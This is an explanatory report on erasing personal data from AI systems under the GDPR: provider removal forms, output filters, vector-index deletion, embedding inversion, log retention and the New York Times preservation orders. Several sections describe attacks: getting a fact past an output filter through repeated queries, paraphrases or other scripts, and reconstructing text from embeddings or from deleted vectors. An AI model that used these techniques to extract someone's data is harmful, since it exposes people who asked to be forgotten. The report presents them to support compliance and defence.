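OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a request process open to people with or without an account. They fill in a form called "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses", giving the details that appear, links to the chats, their reasons and proof of identity. OpenAI then weighs the request against freedom of expression and the public interest. The factors include whether the person has a public role, how old and how sensitive the information is, and whether the person was a child at the time. OpenAI assesses accuracy from the evidence the person supplies and does not investigate disputed facts itself.

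OpenAI treats requests for "erasure" and "objection" together here, and offers to stop the information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. The form asks for specific details, so it may lead to narrower filters than the name blocks of 2024, but OpenAI does not describe the mechanism. OpenAI considers requests to correct or remove false outputs in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models", according to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026).

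Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lets people object to the processing of their data or ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's responses. They can use a form in the help centre or choose "Report legal issue" below the response.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, asks for the person's name and email address, the prompt, and screenshots or other details of the response. It says it has limited ability to find a particular person in its training data because it does not link that data to individuals. If an output is false, Anthropic promises a "reasonable effort" to correct it but says correction may not always be possible.

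All three procedures work best for someone who has already seen the answer they want removed. The policyholder could ask a chatbot about herself and report its answers. But she cannot see the answers her employer gets, and her employer may ask a different question. A provider that regularly tests its own model could find some of these answers before anyone complains.

In June 2023, a person asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data that it had used for training, and later objected to that use. The Data Protection Commission closed the person's complaint in May 2025. According to its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data has no index by person, and that it could search for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address, but would not find every mention of someone that way. OpenAI searched for the complainant's email address and found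 nothing. It also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

Filtering training data in this way can keep the person's data out of later models, which an output filter cannot do, but it leaves existing models unchanged. It also catches only what OpenAI can match to the verified details. The Data Protection Commission treated the complaint as resolved because the person did not respond to its final letter, so the outcome is not a ruling that such a promise satisfies the GDPR.

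### Testing filters against the CNIL's conditions

Where retraining is disproportionate, the CNIL accepts a filter if the controller shows that it is effective and that nobody can circumvent it. Read literally, the second condition would probably rule out every filter on free text. An authority is more likely to ask how much effort it would take to get the data past the filter, as it does when it decides whether a model is anonymous.

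Suppose that the model would reveal a fact about the policyholder with probability p per query, and that the filter misses a fraction m of those answers. The probability that at least one of n independent queries gets the fact past the filter is

1 − (1 − m × p)^n.

If each query has a probability p = 0.001 of disclosing the data, a filter that misses 1% of disclosures reduces an attacker's chance of success in 1,000 queries from 63% to about 1%. With 100,000 queries, the chance is 63% again, so the attack takes 100 times as many queries but is not prevented. A provider that relies on a filter should therefore also limit the number of queries and watch for repeated attempts.

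The calculation assumes that misses are random, which they usually aren't. A filter that matches the policyholder's name may miss an answer about "the woman whose kitchen flooded on Mill Lane". It may also miss her name in Greek or Arabic script, or with Polish or Finnish case endings. If it misses every answer in a certain language, m is 1 for everyone who uses that language, and the filter gives them no protection. A controller therefore has to test the filter on paraphrases and on every language the model can write, including unadvertised ones.

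The three providers' instructions for removal requests include no miss rates for their filters. The closest published measurements are the book tests by Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, in which two commercial models reproduced most of a novel despite their safeguards. Those safeguards may differ from the ones for personal data, so the result is only a reason to ask the providers for their miss rates. People can also bypass filters deliberately, so Graßhoff and colleagues doubt that filters can play much of a role in erasure except in emergencies where every other measure is disproportionate.

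Over-blocking is hard to avoid because very few answers concern any one person. A classifier might catch 99% of disclosures about the policyholder and wrongly block only 0.1% of other answers. If ten answers in 10 million would disclose something about her, it would block nearly all ten, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. The controller can block fewer harmless answers by running the classifier only on answers that mention her name or address, but then it misses answers that describe her without using either.

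The CNIL prefers general masking to lists of names only where producing personal data is not the system's purpose. The insurer's assistant exists partly to tell customers and staff about particular claims, so masking all personal data would make it useless. The insurer could mask details that come from the weights and let through those that come from the index, but the two look alike in a finished answer. It would probably need a rule about the policyholder herself, and therefore a list of names.

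A filter's list of names to block is a new store of personal data, and an unusually revealing one, because it names people who wanted something hidden and may describe what it was. The CNIL requires the controller to secure the list and to assess whether the filter makes membership inference easier. Replacing the names with codes helps only a little, because someone who obtains the list and the coding method can encode likely names and look for matches. The erasure request may also leave a record. OpenAI keeps an audit record of each request so that it can later verify that it complied.

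The filter can also reveal who is on its list, even if the list itself never leaks. Guido Scorza, an Italian data-protection expert, had written publicly about using the right to be forgotten to delete ChatGPT's data about him. His name was later among those that made ChatGPT stop with an error message, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* inferred that OpenAI had handled his request by blocking his name. OpenAI did not confirm this. Scorza had already made his objection public, but the same error message could expose someone who had objected in private.

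This risk would be smaller if the system gave the same reply for a blocked person as for someone it has no information about, because a single answer would then reveal little. This is easier for private people than for well-known ones, because users expect a chatbot to have information about a famous professor and will notice if it provides none.

### Models that run elsewhere

A filter is separate from the model, so it protects people only where someone runs it. In 2024, some names made ChatGPT stop responding but worked normally through OpenAI's API. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. A licence can require users to install one, but nothing in the weights enforces that.

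The CNIL expects the provider of a non-anonymous model to ensure that either it or its users apply the filters, and to give deployers the means to do so. The provider can supply the same masking software to everyone, but if the filter relies on a list of names, the provider would have to send each new objector's name to every deployer, which spreads the information the person wanted to contain. The provider may not even know who all the deployers are, because, according to Graßhoff and colleagues, companies in an AI supply chain typically know only their immediate suppliers and customers.

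### What filters do better than deletion

A filter can take effect long before a retrained model is ready. OpenAI agreed to one for Hood within his 28-day deadline, and a developer is very unlikely to retrain a large base model in that time for one person. Adding a filter rule also takes very little computing power compared with a training run, so a provider can act on a request even when it is unsure whether the law requires it to.

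Filtering mistakes are also easy to undo. OpenAI lifted its block on the name David Mayer within days and did not have to change the model. A developer that damages a model through approximate unlearning has to go back to an earlier copy, which still contains the data.

A filter on the final answer also works wherever the data came from. If a web search finds the newspaper article about the policyholder, a filter can keep the article out of the answer, but retraining the model will not.

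The case for filters is strongest when a model makes a false statement that appears in no training record. If OpenAI had retrained its model without any document that mentioned Holmen, the new model might have invented another story about him, perhaps more readily because it would have known less. A filter can block the accusation even if nobody knows what produced it. Giving the model accurate information can also help, as web search apparently did for Holmen, but the search has to find reliable pages about the right person. For a private citizen there may be none, and then the system should answer that it doesn't know.

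## What does it take to delete a record from a retrieval index?

Regulators treat the retrieval index as the part of an AI system where erasure works. One command is usually enough to remove an entry from search results, but to erase the policyholder's data, the insurer also has to find every entry about her, make sure the database really deletes them, and stop the next update from restoring them.

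### From an email to index entries

Before the assistant can search an email, software cleans up the text and cuts it into passages, or chunks. The DSK describes two ways to cut the text. The simpler one cuts after a fixed number of characters, which can separate a sentence from its context. The other uses a language model to divide the text by meaning. Neighbouring chunks often overlap, so a sentence at a boundary is complete in at least one of them. The database stores each chunk with its embedding, also called a vector, and with metadata such as the file name, date and author.

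Suppose the policyholder sent an email of 2,000 characters, and the software splits it into chunks of 500 characters that overlap by 100. A new chunk starts every 400 characters, so her email becomes five chunks, and some of its sentences are in two of them. If she gave her name only when she signed off, only the last chunk contains it, while the others contain phrases like "my kitchen" and "my claim".

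### Finding every passage about her

If each entry records which document it came from, the insurer can find all five chunks with one lookup. Otherwise, it has to compare the text of the chunks with her emails.

The metadata needs a separate search. Word and PDF files regularly contain an author's name in their metadata, whatever the text is about, according to *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, a short guide from Bavaria's data-protection commissioner (BayLfD). A PDF letter the policyholder wrote may therefore identify her in a field that a text search doesn't cover.

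Passages by other people are harder to find. A neighbour may have written about "the woman whose kitchen flooded" without naming her. The insurer can search for her address, telephone number and claim number, then describe the flood in a few ways and search for passages with a similar meaning. This second search always returns the nearest passages, whether or not they concern her, so an employee has to read them and decide where to stop.

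The search is also approximate, because databases give up a little accuracy for speed. In a test reported in *MERIT* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), one index found 99.6% of the ten entries truly nearest to a query. That is good enough for answering questions, but for an erasure request the insurer can run a slower search that compares the description with every vector.

Some chunks will concern both the policyholder and someone else. The insurer can cut the sentence about her and keep the rest, but must then compute a new vector, because the old one still reflects the deleted sentence.

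### Stopping the next synchronisation from restoring it

An index is a copy of documents stored elsewhere, and a synchronisation job keeps it up to date. If the insurer deletes only the index entries, the job may find that the source email has no entries and index it again. The insurer should therefore pause the job, delete the source email, and then delete the chunks, vectors and metadata.

If the insurer has to keep the source, for example because it needs the claim file in a lawsuit, it has to mark the document as excluded from indexing, and the indexing job has to check for that mark. Marking documents by their identifiers avoids creating another list of people who asked for erasure. But the mark can get lost if someone forwards the email or saves it in another folder, because the copy may get a new identifier.

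In their survey of unlearning, Xu and colleagues say a deletion must cover anything that could bring the data back. They also require tests to pass both immediately after the deletion and at later times. The insurer should therefore repeat its searches after the next synchronisation.

### Why a database may only mark an entry as deleted

Comparing every question with millions of vectors would be slow, so many vector databases connect the entries in a graph. The most common design, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each entry to some of its nearest neighbours and arranges the links in layers. The top layer contains a few entries, which lets a search cover long distances quickly, and the bottom layer contains all of them. A search starts at the top, keeps moving to linked entries closer to the question, and works its way down.

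Searches therefore also pass through each entry to reach others. If the database simply removes the policyholder's entry, later searches may no longer reach some entries unrelated to her.

Repairing the graph is difficult because each entry stores only its outgoing links. After an entry is deleted, the index has no record of which other entries pointed to it. Wu, Jin and colleagues explain that storing links in both directions would double the size of this part of the index, while searching for the incoming links makes each deletion slower.

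Many databases avoid the problem by attaching a deletion marker, or tombstone, to the entry. Searches still pass through the entry but leave it out of the results. Later, a consolidation pass removes the marked entries and repairs the links around them, as *When to Repair a Graph ANN Index* (2026) describes.

*Ghost Vectors* tested what remains in the meantime by putting 5,000 records into ChromaDB, a widely used vector database, and deleting 500 with its normal command. Queries no longer returned those records, but the files on disk stayed the same size, and the researchers read all 500 vectors back from them. The HNSW index they tested in FAISS, a search library, has no delete function, so an application has to hide the entries itself or rebuild the index.

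Their evidence on a third database, Weaviate, is weaker. They could not read its files and inferred that the vectors were still there because the database grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. But according to Weaviate's *vector index* documentation, the database regularly cleans up its tombstones, which can take longer as the index grows. So growth shortly after a deletion doesn't show that the vectors stay permanently.

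Tests through the normal query interface cannot detect any of this. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted records in 270 trials across five systems, and none of the deleted records appeared in the top 40 results afterwards. They argue that deleted records still influence searches, because the top five results changed more when they deleted one of those five than when they deleted a similar record outside the top five. But any successful deletion should have this effect, since another record has to fill the empty place. The change was just as large after they rebuilt the whole index without the deleted records, so it probably shows only that the record is gone.

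The insurer therefore needs to know when its database physically removes marked entries:

- Pinecone, which runs vector databases for other companies, cleans up unneeded files every four hours in each section of its storage and every week across all sections. A monthly scan looks for files that its records have lost track of. This schedule does not tell a customer how soon a particular record's file becomes unneeded.
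- In OpenSearch, deleted documents stay in the graph until the system merges its storage segments, according to a forum reply in *Removing items from k-NN index*. An operator who can't wait can force the merge.

The company is still storing the data until the clean-up. Waiting a few days to remove it is easier to reconcile with erasure "without undue delay" than marking it as deleted and never removing it.

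### What physical deletion costs

Deleting one person's entries takes very little computing time. On a collection of 10 million vectors, Wu, Jin and colleagues measured 0.022 milliseconds to insert an entry into an HNSW graph and 0.048 milliseconds to delete one with an existing repair method. For Vamana, another type of graph, insertion took 0.072 milliseconds and deletion took 0.217 or 1.009, depending on the method. Even at the slowest of these rates, deleting 100 entries about the policyholder would take about a tenth of a second. The researchers' own method deletes an entry in nearly the same time as it takes to insert one.

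The larger problem is that deletions gradually damage the graph. With the HNSW repair method, searches found 99.6% of the true nearest entries before any deletions and 98.8% after half the entries were deleted. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) compared several strategies while removing 80% of the entries, and accuracy fell fastest without link repair. Few companies will receive erasure requests for half their index, but ordinary updates also damage the graph, because replacing a document usually means deleting its old entries and inserting new ones.

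Many operators therefore rebuild the index after a certain number of deletions, as *SHINE* (2025) notes. Rebuilding it from the remaining records removes the marked entries and restores the graph. In a small test with 500 deleted vectors, *Ghost Vectors* measured 2.25 seconds for a full rebuild.

The same researchers propose encrypting the deleted vectors and destroying the key, which took 2.5 milliseconds. They rate this as far safer than rebuilding, because an attacker who copied the index before the rebuild could still read the deleted vectors. The comparison is unfair because vectors copied before the encryption also remain readable, as the researchers acknowledge elsewhere. The encrypted entries stay in the graph as noise, so the index still needs a clean-up later. The method's real advantage is speed, provided the key is gone, and an ordinary delete command in SQLite, the database they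 used, can leave it on disk.

### Turning embeddings back into text

A leftover vector matters because it can reveal personal data. Under the Bavarian commissioner's guide, vectors made from personal data generally remain personal data, because a similarity search allows conclusions about the underlying text. An attacker can often reconstruct the text itself.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to guess a text from its embedding. Their program computes the embedding of the guess, compares it with the target, and uses the difference to correct the guess. After many rounds it looks for the text x̂ whose embedding points most nearly in the same direction as the target e:

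x̂ = the text x that maximises cos(φ(x), e).

Here φ is the embedding model, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The attacker must be able to submit texts to the model but does not need to see inside it.

The method exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages. In hospital notes cut to the same length, with invented names in place of the patients' real ones, it recovered 89% of full names. Longer passages were harder to recover, and with an OpenAI embedding model and passages of about 81 tokens, it recovered only 8% exactly. But the reconstructions still matched the originals closely, with an average word-overlap score of 84 out of 100. A reconstruction that gets some words wrong but includes the policyholder's name and the flood would still disclose her data.

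*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) repeated the experiments and confirmed the main results. It also found that the attack works poorly on texts much longer or shorter than those it was trained on. The attack still recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones, although passwords have little meaning for an embedding to capture.

Newer commercial embeddings are also vulnerable. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, attacked a more recent OpenAI model and recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts exactly, compared with 24.5% of general ones. The prompts were only 60 to 80 characters long, and many health questions start in similar ways, so the rate for medical records could be quite different. Training the attack on the OpenAI model took about two and a half days on five graphics processors. An attacker may not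 need that training, since Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, recover the main meaning of a text without training a separate model for each type of embedding.

Some indexes store pictures of whole pages, such as an insurer's scanned claim forms, as about a thousand vectors per page, one for each small patch. In *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) reconstructed page images from such vectors and recovered 47% of the words. When they used a reconstructed page as a search query, the original page ranked first 98.4% of the time. Storing the vectors in random order cut word recovery to about 8%, but a second model recovered the order well enough to identify the original page in 93.5% of cases.

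*Ghost Vectors* applied text reconstruction to entries that a database had marked as deleted. The attack recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places from 98 biographies of living people. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until the researchers trained it on medical text. It never recovered a date of birth or a medical record number from their synthetic patient records.

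These rates are high enough that the insurer should delete vectors along with the text, though they vary too much to say how much of a given vector an attacker could read. Rounding the numbers in each vector to save space is not a reliable alternative. Seputis and Langerak found that rounding greatly weakened the attack, but a similar step in *Ghost Vectors* preserved 93% of the reconstruction quality, perhaps because those reconstructions were already rough.

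Many systems store text beside its vector in the database, so a thief could read the text without reconstructing anything. Reconstruction matters most when an operator deletes the text but keeps the vector, or sends only vectors to an outside company, believing they are anonymous.

### Summaries, knowledge graphs and stored memories

The index may also contain text that software generated from the policyholder's emails, such as a summary of the claim file. Deleting the emails does not change the summary. If the system recorded which documents went into the summary, the insurer can delete it and generate a new one from the documents that remain. The insurer should not base the new summary on the old one, because the deleted facts could carry over.

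Some systems use a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between people, places and events. One link might connect the policyholder to a claim, and another the claim to a flood on Mill Lane. If the insurer deletes only the entry with her name, the remaining links still describe a customer on Mill Lane with a settled claim. The insurer also has to check the facts linked to her entry and any summaries the system generated from them.

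An assistant's stored memories cause a similar problem. The insurer's assistant keeps none, but if it did, and an employee complained to it about the policyholder, it might save a note that "the Mill Lane customer disputes every estimate". The system would file this note under the employee's account, so a search by the policyholder's customer number would miss it. The insurer would have to search the memories of every user who might have discussed her.

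It would also have to deal with the conversation behind the note, because if that stays in the employee's chat history, the assistant may read it again and write a new note. Xu and colleagues describe a demanding standard for such cases, in which the operator replays the history without the deleted event and compares the result with what the system now stores. An operator can do this only if it kept enough of the history, which means keeping more personal data about everyone else.

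### Live web search

If the assistant can search the web, it may find the newspaper article about the policyholder, even though the insurer has never held a copy. The software fetches the page and adds passages from it to the prompt, sometimes after building a temporary index. The insurer can delete that index and any cached results, but the next search may fetch the article again.

The insurer can block the article's address so that its text never reaches the model. This is more precise than filtering finished answers, but it does not stop the assistant from finding a copy on another site. The policyholder has to ask the newspaper to remove the article itself, and the newspaper may refuse on grounds of freedom of expression. She can also ask a search engine to stop showing the link in searches for her name.

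The DSK expects organisations to check that they are allowed to use any outside source they connect, and that the source is suitable and accurate. In its view, web search usually fails these conditions. An insurer that follows this advice would leave web search off, or limit it to sites the insurer has checked.

### Asking with retrieval on and off

After every copy is deleted from the index, the assistant may still answer from its weights, even if its instructions tell it to use only the retrieved documents. The insurer can check for this by asking the same questions with retrieval on and then off, and should do so both before and after the deletion.

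| Fact appears with retrieval on | Fact appears with retrieval off | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | It comes from the index or another connected source |
| Yes | Yes | The weights can supply it, and the index may contain it too |
| No | Yes | The weights can supply it, but the retrieved passages or instructions lead the model to a different answer |
| No | No | The questions did not bring it out |

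For the "off" condition, the insurer has to disable the index, web search, stored memories, earlier conversation and the answer cache. Otherwise one of them could supply the fact, and the insurer might wrongly attribute it to the weights. The insurer should keep the model version, settings and instructions the same across conditions, and the questions must not give away the answer.

A correct answer with retrieval off can also be a guess. If most water damage claims end in a settlement, the model may answer that the policyholder's did too. The insurer can ask the same question about invented customers. If the model gives the same answer for them, it probably has no specific information about the policyholder. Asking for the exact settlement amount is a better test than asking a yes-or-no question, because the model is much less likely to guess the amount correctly.

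The insurer also has to ask many times, in different wordings. A model that reveals a fact in 3% of its answers will still give 100 answers in a row without it about 5% of the time, since 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. A hundred clean answers therefore suggest that the rate for those questions is below about 3%, but even a rate just under 3% may be too high if the fact is a medical diagnosis.

If the fact appears only with retrieval on, the insurer should be able to find the entry it missed by checking the passages that the application added to the prompt. If the fact appears with retrieval off and is unlikely to be a guess, further work on the index will not help. The insurer then has to retrain the fine-tuned model without her emails, or filter the model's answers until it can retrain.

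## How long may conversation logs outlast an erasure request?

The GDPR sets no retention period for conversation logs, so whether a company may keep an entry after an erasure request depends on the usual grounds and exceptions in Article 17. For example, the company may be able to keep an entry it still needs to investigate an attack. A standard retention period is not enough justification by itself, so if the insurer normally keeps logs for two years, it still has to explain why it needs the policyholder's entries for that long.

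### What companies log and why

Services save chat history, the log that users can see, so that people can return to a conversation. OpenAI may store two other kinds of record when another company's software sends prompts through its API. Abuse monitoring logs can contain the prompts, the answers and the results of automated misuse checks. "Application state" is the stored data a feature needs to work, such as earlier turns of a conversation.

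Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains why checking each prompt as it arrives is not enough to detect misuse. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and each may look harmless alone. If an automated check flags a conversation, an employee may read it.

People also read conversations to improve the product. Google has reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. Users rate answers too, with thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and the provider usually stores the conversation with the rating.

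Agents, assistants that carry out tasks by operating other software, leave the most detailed logs, and these can last a long time. Google collects the steps the model takes, screen captures, and cookies that contain login information for websites. If an agent at the insurer processed the policyholder's claim, its log could contain whole pages from the claims system. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company stores transcripts from its agent products Claude Code and Cowork for six years by default when business customers' sessions run on users' own machines. OpenAI keeps the application state of agents on its API until the customer deletes it.

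Deleting a chat may leave related records in place. In ChatGPT, a file saved to the user's library stays there after the user deletes the chat, and deleting Gemini activity does not delete what Gemini saved in other Google services.

### Conversations between other people

Companies file logs by account, so a search by a policyholder's customer number misses what other people wrote about her. An employee at her insurer may have asked the company's assistant whether she was exaggerating her losses, and a neighbour may have asked ChatGPT for help with a letter about her flooded kitchen. She probably doesn't know about either conversation.

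The insurer can search its own logs for her details and remove only the passages about her, as in the retrieval index. This is harder at the scale of ChatGPT. In a December court brief, OpenAI (2025) said that it compresses conversations for long-term storage and can then search only limited metadata, such as the date, so it would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every one that mentions a certain name. The newspapers suing OpenAI dispute this and accuse it of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If such tools exist, OpenAI could probably use them to search for a person's name too.

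De-identification makes the search even harder. OpenAI's process for the lawsuit removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but not private facts such as medical details. OpenAI itself argued that this does not guarantee anonymity, citing AOL's 2006 publication of search queries from 650,000 users without their names. Two *New York Times* reporters identified one of those users from her searches. A de-identified chat can therefore still be personal data under the GDPR's test, although the company may no longer be able to find it when the person asks. Article 11 would then let the company refuse the erasure request unless the person can supply details that locate the chat.

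### Retention periods at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

*Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's retention periods for consumers, and *How long do you store my data?* gives Anthropic's. *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives Anthropic's periods for businesses. Google's Gemini notice covers only the Gemini app, not the API. Google last updated the notice on 29 June 2026 and the accompanying answers on 10 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic don't date most of their pages, so the table gives their published periods as of early December 2026.

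| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini app) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chat | Until the user deletes it | No fixed period; the user can delete it at any time | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted consumer chat | Up to 30 days, or longer if already de-identified or needed for security or legal reasons | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for flagged chats, legal duties and disputes | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen it |
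| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business accounts, unless flagged | 72 hours |
| Chat with a user's rating or feedback | No separate period | 5 years | Up to 3 years |
| API prompts and answers | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some features store data until the customer deletes it | Up to 30 days; some features store data until the customer deletes it | Outside the notice |
| Flagged content | No fixed maximum on the API if OpenAI needs it to prevent harm | Up to 2 years; the safety scores up to 7 years | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen it |
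| Zero-retention contract | Eligible features store no prompts or answers, with exceptions for safety | Eligible features store no prompts or answers, with exceptions for flagged content and the strongest models | Outside the notice |

"Zero retention" contracts, which are for business customers, have exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and it may withdraw zero retention for particular models after notifying the customer. According to Anthropic's description of these contracts, it still keeps the results of its safety checks and can keep flagged conversations for two years. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has also required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, on its own platform and on other companies' clouds. Some eligible customers can avoid this requirement through a newer arrangement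 that sends the safety data to their own storage.

An insurer with a zero-retention contract should therefore not tell a customer that its provider never stores anything. The contract usually doesn't cover long jobs, uploaded files or hosted agents, so the insurer needs to check the terms for the model and for each feature.

The longer periods for flagged content are also hard to apply to someone who was only mentioned. Suppose an automated check flags the neighbour's conversation because he asked how to break into the policyholder's email. The provider has a good reason to keep evidence about him, and may need her name to understand the threat. But if the conversation was flagged for something else and he mentioned her only in passing, the provider could remove her details and still investigate.

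### When agreeing to training lengthens retention

In 2025 Anthropic started asking consumers whether it could train models on their chats, and required existing users to choose by 8 October to keep using Claude. For those who agreed, it extended retention of new and resumed chats to five years and keeps them in de-identified form (Anthropic, 2025). If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic won't use it to train future models, but it doesn't specify on its retention page whether it deletes the de-identified copy before the five years end.

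Google's setting for saving a user's activity also lets the company use that activity for training and human review. Google keeps chats for 18 months by default when the setting is on and for 72 hours when it is off. If a user sends feedback with the setting off, Google receives up to the last 24 hours of their chats, which it can use to improve its models and keep for up to three years.

### The New York Times case

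A US lawsuit forced OpenAI to suspend its normal deletion for over four months in 2025. *The New York Times* and other newspapers had sued the company for copyright infringement, and wanted its logs as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In January 2025 they asked the court to make OpenAI preserve the logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the exchange of evidence, refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that users wanted these chats deleted and that privacy laws around the world provided for such requests.

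The newspapers asked again, and this time Wang agreed. Her order of 13 May 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Wang noted that OpenAI still had not said whether it would preserve such data without an order, and that the newspapers' figures suggested it was deleting a significant number of conversations.

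Three days later, Wang refused to reconsider the order. She thought it too early to decide whether it was proportionate (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, 2025). OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, objecting that the order disregarded its users' privacy decisions (OpenAI, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, 2025). Stein left the order in place on 26 June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025).

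The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Zero retention protected its customers because OpenAI had no logs of their prompts to preserve.

The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the court approved on 9 October, ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Wherever the users are, however, it must continue to preserve logs from accounts associated with a list of website domains chosen by the newspapers, which includes British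 and Spanish sites. For other users, OpenAI said it would store the data from April to September 2025 separately and limit access to a small legal and security team.

### The 20 million conversations

The parties also argued over a different set of logs, a sample of the older conversations in OpenAI's long-term storage. The newspapers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and settled for 20 million. OpenAI expected to search this sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but the newspapers wanted the whole sample.

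Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole de-identified sample in November 2025. She confirmed the order on 3 December and extended it the next day to book authors suing in the same proceedings. She reasoned that conversations containing the newspapers' text were relevant to their claims, and that the rest were relevant to OpenAI's defence that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things. She thought users were protected because the sample was a tiny fraction of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI was de-identifying it, and a court order restricted who could see it.

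OpenAI replied that a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status is still private after their name is removed. It also pointed out that the court had refused to make the *Times* hand over its own chat logs. The newspapers estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were directly relevant. Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

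In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs and hiding its search tools. OpenAI denies hiding evidence, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

### Does a US court order justify keeping data in the EU?

Article 17(3)(b) of the GDPR lets a controller keep data that it needs to comply with a legal obligation, but only if the obligation comes from EU or member-state law. Article 6(3) sets the same limit when a company uses a legal obligation as its basis for processing. An order from a New York court binds OpenAI under US law but does not meet this condition. A company in OpenAI's position could therefore risk a penalty in the US for deleting a chat and in the EU for keeping it.

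Article 17(3)(e), the exception for establishing, exercising or defending legal claims, is more promising because it doesn't require the claim to be in a European court. OpenAI could argue that it needed the logs to defend itself, especially because a US court can punish a party that destroys evidence.

The May order covered every deleted chat on the affected plans. OpenAI would have struggled to convince a European regulator that keeping them all was "necessary", because it was itself telling the New York court that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case. Wang's finding that ordinary chats were relevant to OpenAI's defence somewhat supports keeping them, but a sample would have been enough, as the later agreement on 20 million conversations showed. The October agreement removed most of this conflict by releasing the European data from the preservation requirement. When users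 asked whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI answered only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the newspapers' demand.

The GDPR also limits when logs can be handed over. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, unless the GDPR allows the transfer on other grounds. Article 49 provides one such ground for transfers that are necessary for legal claims. So if the 20 million conversations include any from European users, the argument again depends on how many of them the lawsuit needs.

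If the policyholder sues the insurer over her claim in an EU court, the insurer may keep the chats in which she discussed the damage, but the lawsuit gives it no reason to keep her questions about travel insurance. It should move the relevant chats to separate storage, limit access to the people handling the lawsuit, and delete the chats once no further legal claim is realistic.

This resembles what the GDPR calls restriction. Under Article 18, the controller may store restricted data but may otherwise use it only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for important public interests. Restriction is a right of the person, though, and not an option that a company can choose to avoid erasure. It applies in four situations:

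- the person disputes the data's accuracy, and the controller needs time to check it;
- the processing is unlawful, but the person prefers restriction to erasure;
- the controller no longer needs the data, but the person needs it for a legal claim;
- the person has objected to the processing, and the controller is still considering whether its own grounds override the objection.

The policyholder herself might want restriction. If she missed a deadline because the assistant wrongly told her that the insurer had settled her claim, the log is her best evidence. She should ask the insurer to preserve that conversation before asking it to erase the rest.

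### From log to training set

Deleting a log removes personal data only if no one has used the log for training. If the insurer fine-tunes its assistant on past chats, deleting a log entry afterwards changes neither the training file nor the weights, and only retraining reliably removes the entry's effect on the weights. Anthropic similarly warns users that deleting a chat does not remove it from models already trained or from training runs in progress.

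The easiest protection is to keep the chat out of training. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, and ChatGPT users can turn training off. But only the account holder can make these choices. The policyholder can't opt out for her neighbour's chats, so the provider also needs to remove personal details from the chats it selects for training.

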